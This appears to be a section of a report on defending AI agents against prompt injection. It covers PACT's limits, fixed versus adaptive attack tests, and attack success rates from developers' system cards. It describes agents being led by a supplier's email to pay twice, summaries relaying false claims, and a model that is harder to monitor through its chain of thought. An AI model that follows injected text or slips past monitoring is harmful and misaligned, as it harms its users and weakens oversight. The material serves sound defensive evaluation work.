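PACT's guarantee holds only if the labels are right. In a test on 20 real tools, automatic labelling software got 87% of the roles and 77% of the sources right. A wrong role mostly blocks legitimate work, but a wrong source can be more dangerous because it may lead PACT to treat a stranger's text as trustworthy.

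### Harm that limits on actions do not prevent

Fan and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from PACT's guarantee. In one, the agent makes a harmful choice using only trusted values. For example, the supplier's email might persuade the agent that a payment never arrived, so that it pays again. PACT would allow the second payment because the account number and the amount would both come from the user.

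Harmful text can also appear where outside text is allowed. For example, a summary may repeat the supplier's false claim, and the manager may act on it. Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about other defences that restrict tool calls, including CaMeL. About half of Zang and colleagues' attacks on an agent's advice succeeded against CaMeL. These defences also rely on each tool doing what its maker claims, so they do not address a tool that secretly steals data while doing its advertised job.

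In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) found that making an agent stop whenever its own review raised a safety flag cut the attack success rate from 48.3% to 10.8% in a pooled test.

### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test shows whether a defence stops attack texts written in advance. But a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try something else, and developers may have trained the agent on texts similar to those in the test. An adaptive test lets the attacker revise its text based on how the defended agent responds, either by training an attacking model or by searching through many versions.

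The table shows how much results for Llama 3.1 8B can differ between the two kinds of test. Meta-SecAlign is an earlier defence that trains a model to prefer safe responses over hijacked ones.

| Defence | Attack success, fixed attacks (%) | Attack success, adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.95 | 69.5 |
| Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning | 1.26 | 17.5 |
| PIPETTE | 0.43 | 2.5 |

Meta-SecAlign looked slightly safer than Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning in the fixed test but was far weaker in the adaptive test. The tasks also changed between the two tests, so adaptation may not explain all of the increase in either row.

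PIPETTE was tested against a different adaptive attacker, so the table does not show that PIPETTE is the strongest defence. The best of He et al.'s own adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time, whereas RL-Hammer succeeded 69.5% of the time in the other study. An adaptive test measures a defence against one attacker, and a stronger attacker may succeed more often.

The same caution applies to PIPETTE's results on larger models. With up to about 250 attempts per task, PIPETTE reduced the best attack's success rate from 70% to 5% of tasks on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b. The attacker used models with four billion parameters and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The test covered only 40 tasks, so even if every attack had failed, the true success rate could still be about 7%.

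People can adapt too. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition on indirect prompt injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the United States and Britain. OpenAI later recreated the competition's test environment to see whether GPT-Red could handle situations it had not trained on.

### Results published by developers

The measured success rate of an attack can vary greatly with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts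 failed.

If each attack attempt on the computer task had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached about 79% after eight attempts. Reaching that rate took 200 attempts, which suggests that some situations were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. Neither the single-attempt rate nor the 200-attempt rate fully shows this variation on its own.

Later models have done better on some tests. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents. Mythos 5 also had the lowest attack success rate recorded up to then on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to a summary of the card by the consulting firm Digital Applied (2026), the adaptive attack success rate in coding was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for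 Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

What 0.41% means depends on how Anthropic counted successes. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model resisted every attempt in nearly all scenarios. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

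TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI considers its later model, GPT-6 Astra, more robust.

These results cannot replace tests of the current flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Newer models may resist more attacks, but they may also have different tools and safeguards, either of which can change the attack success rate.

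OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. But it found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and recommends developing checks that use more than a model's chain of thought.
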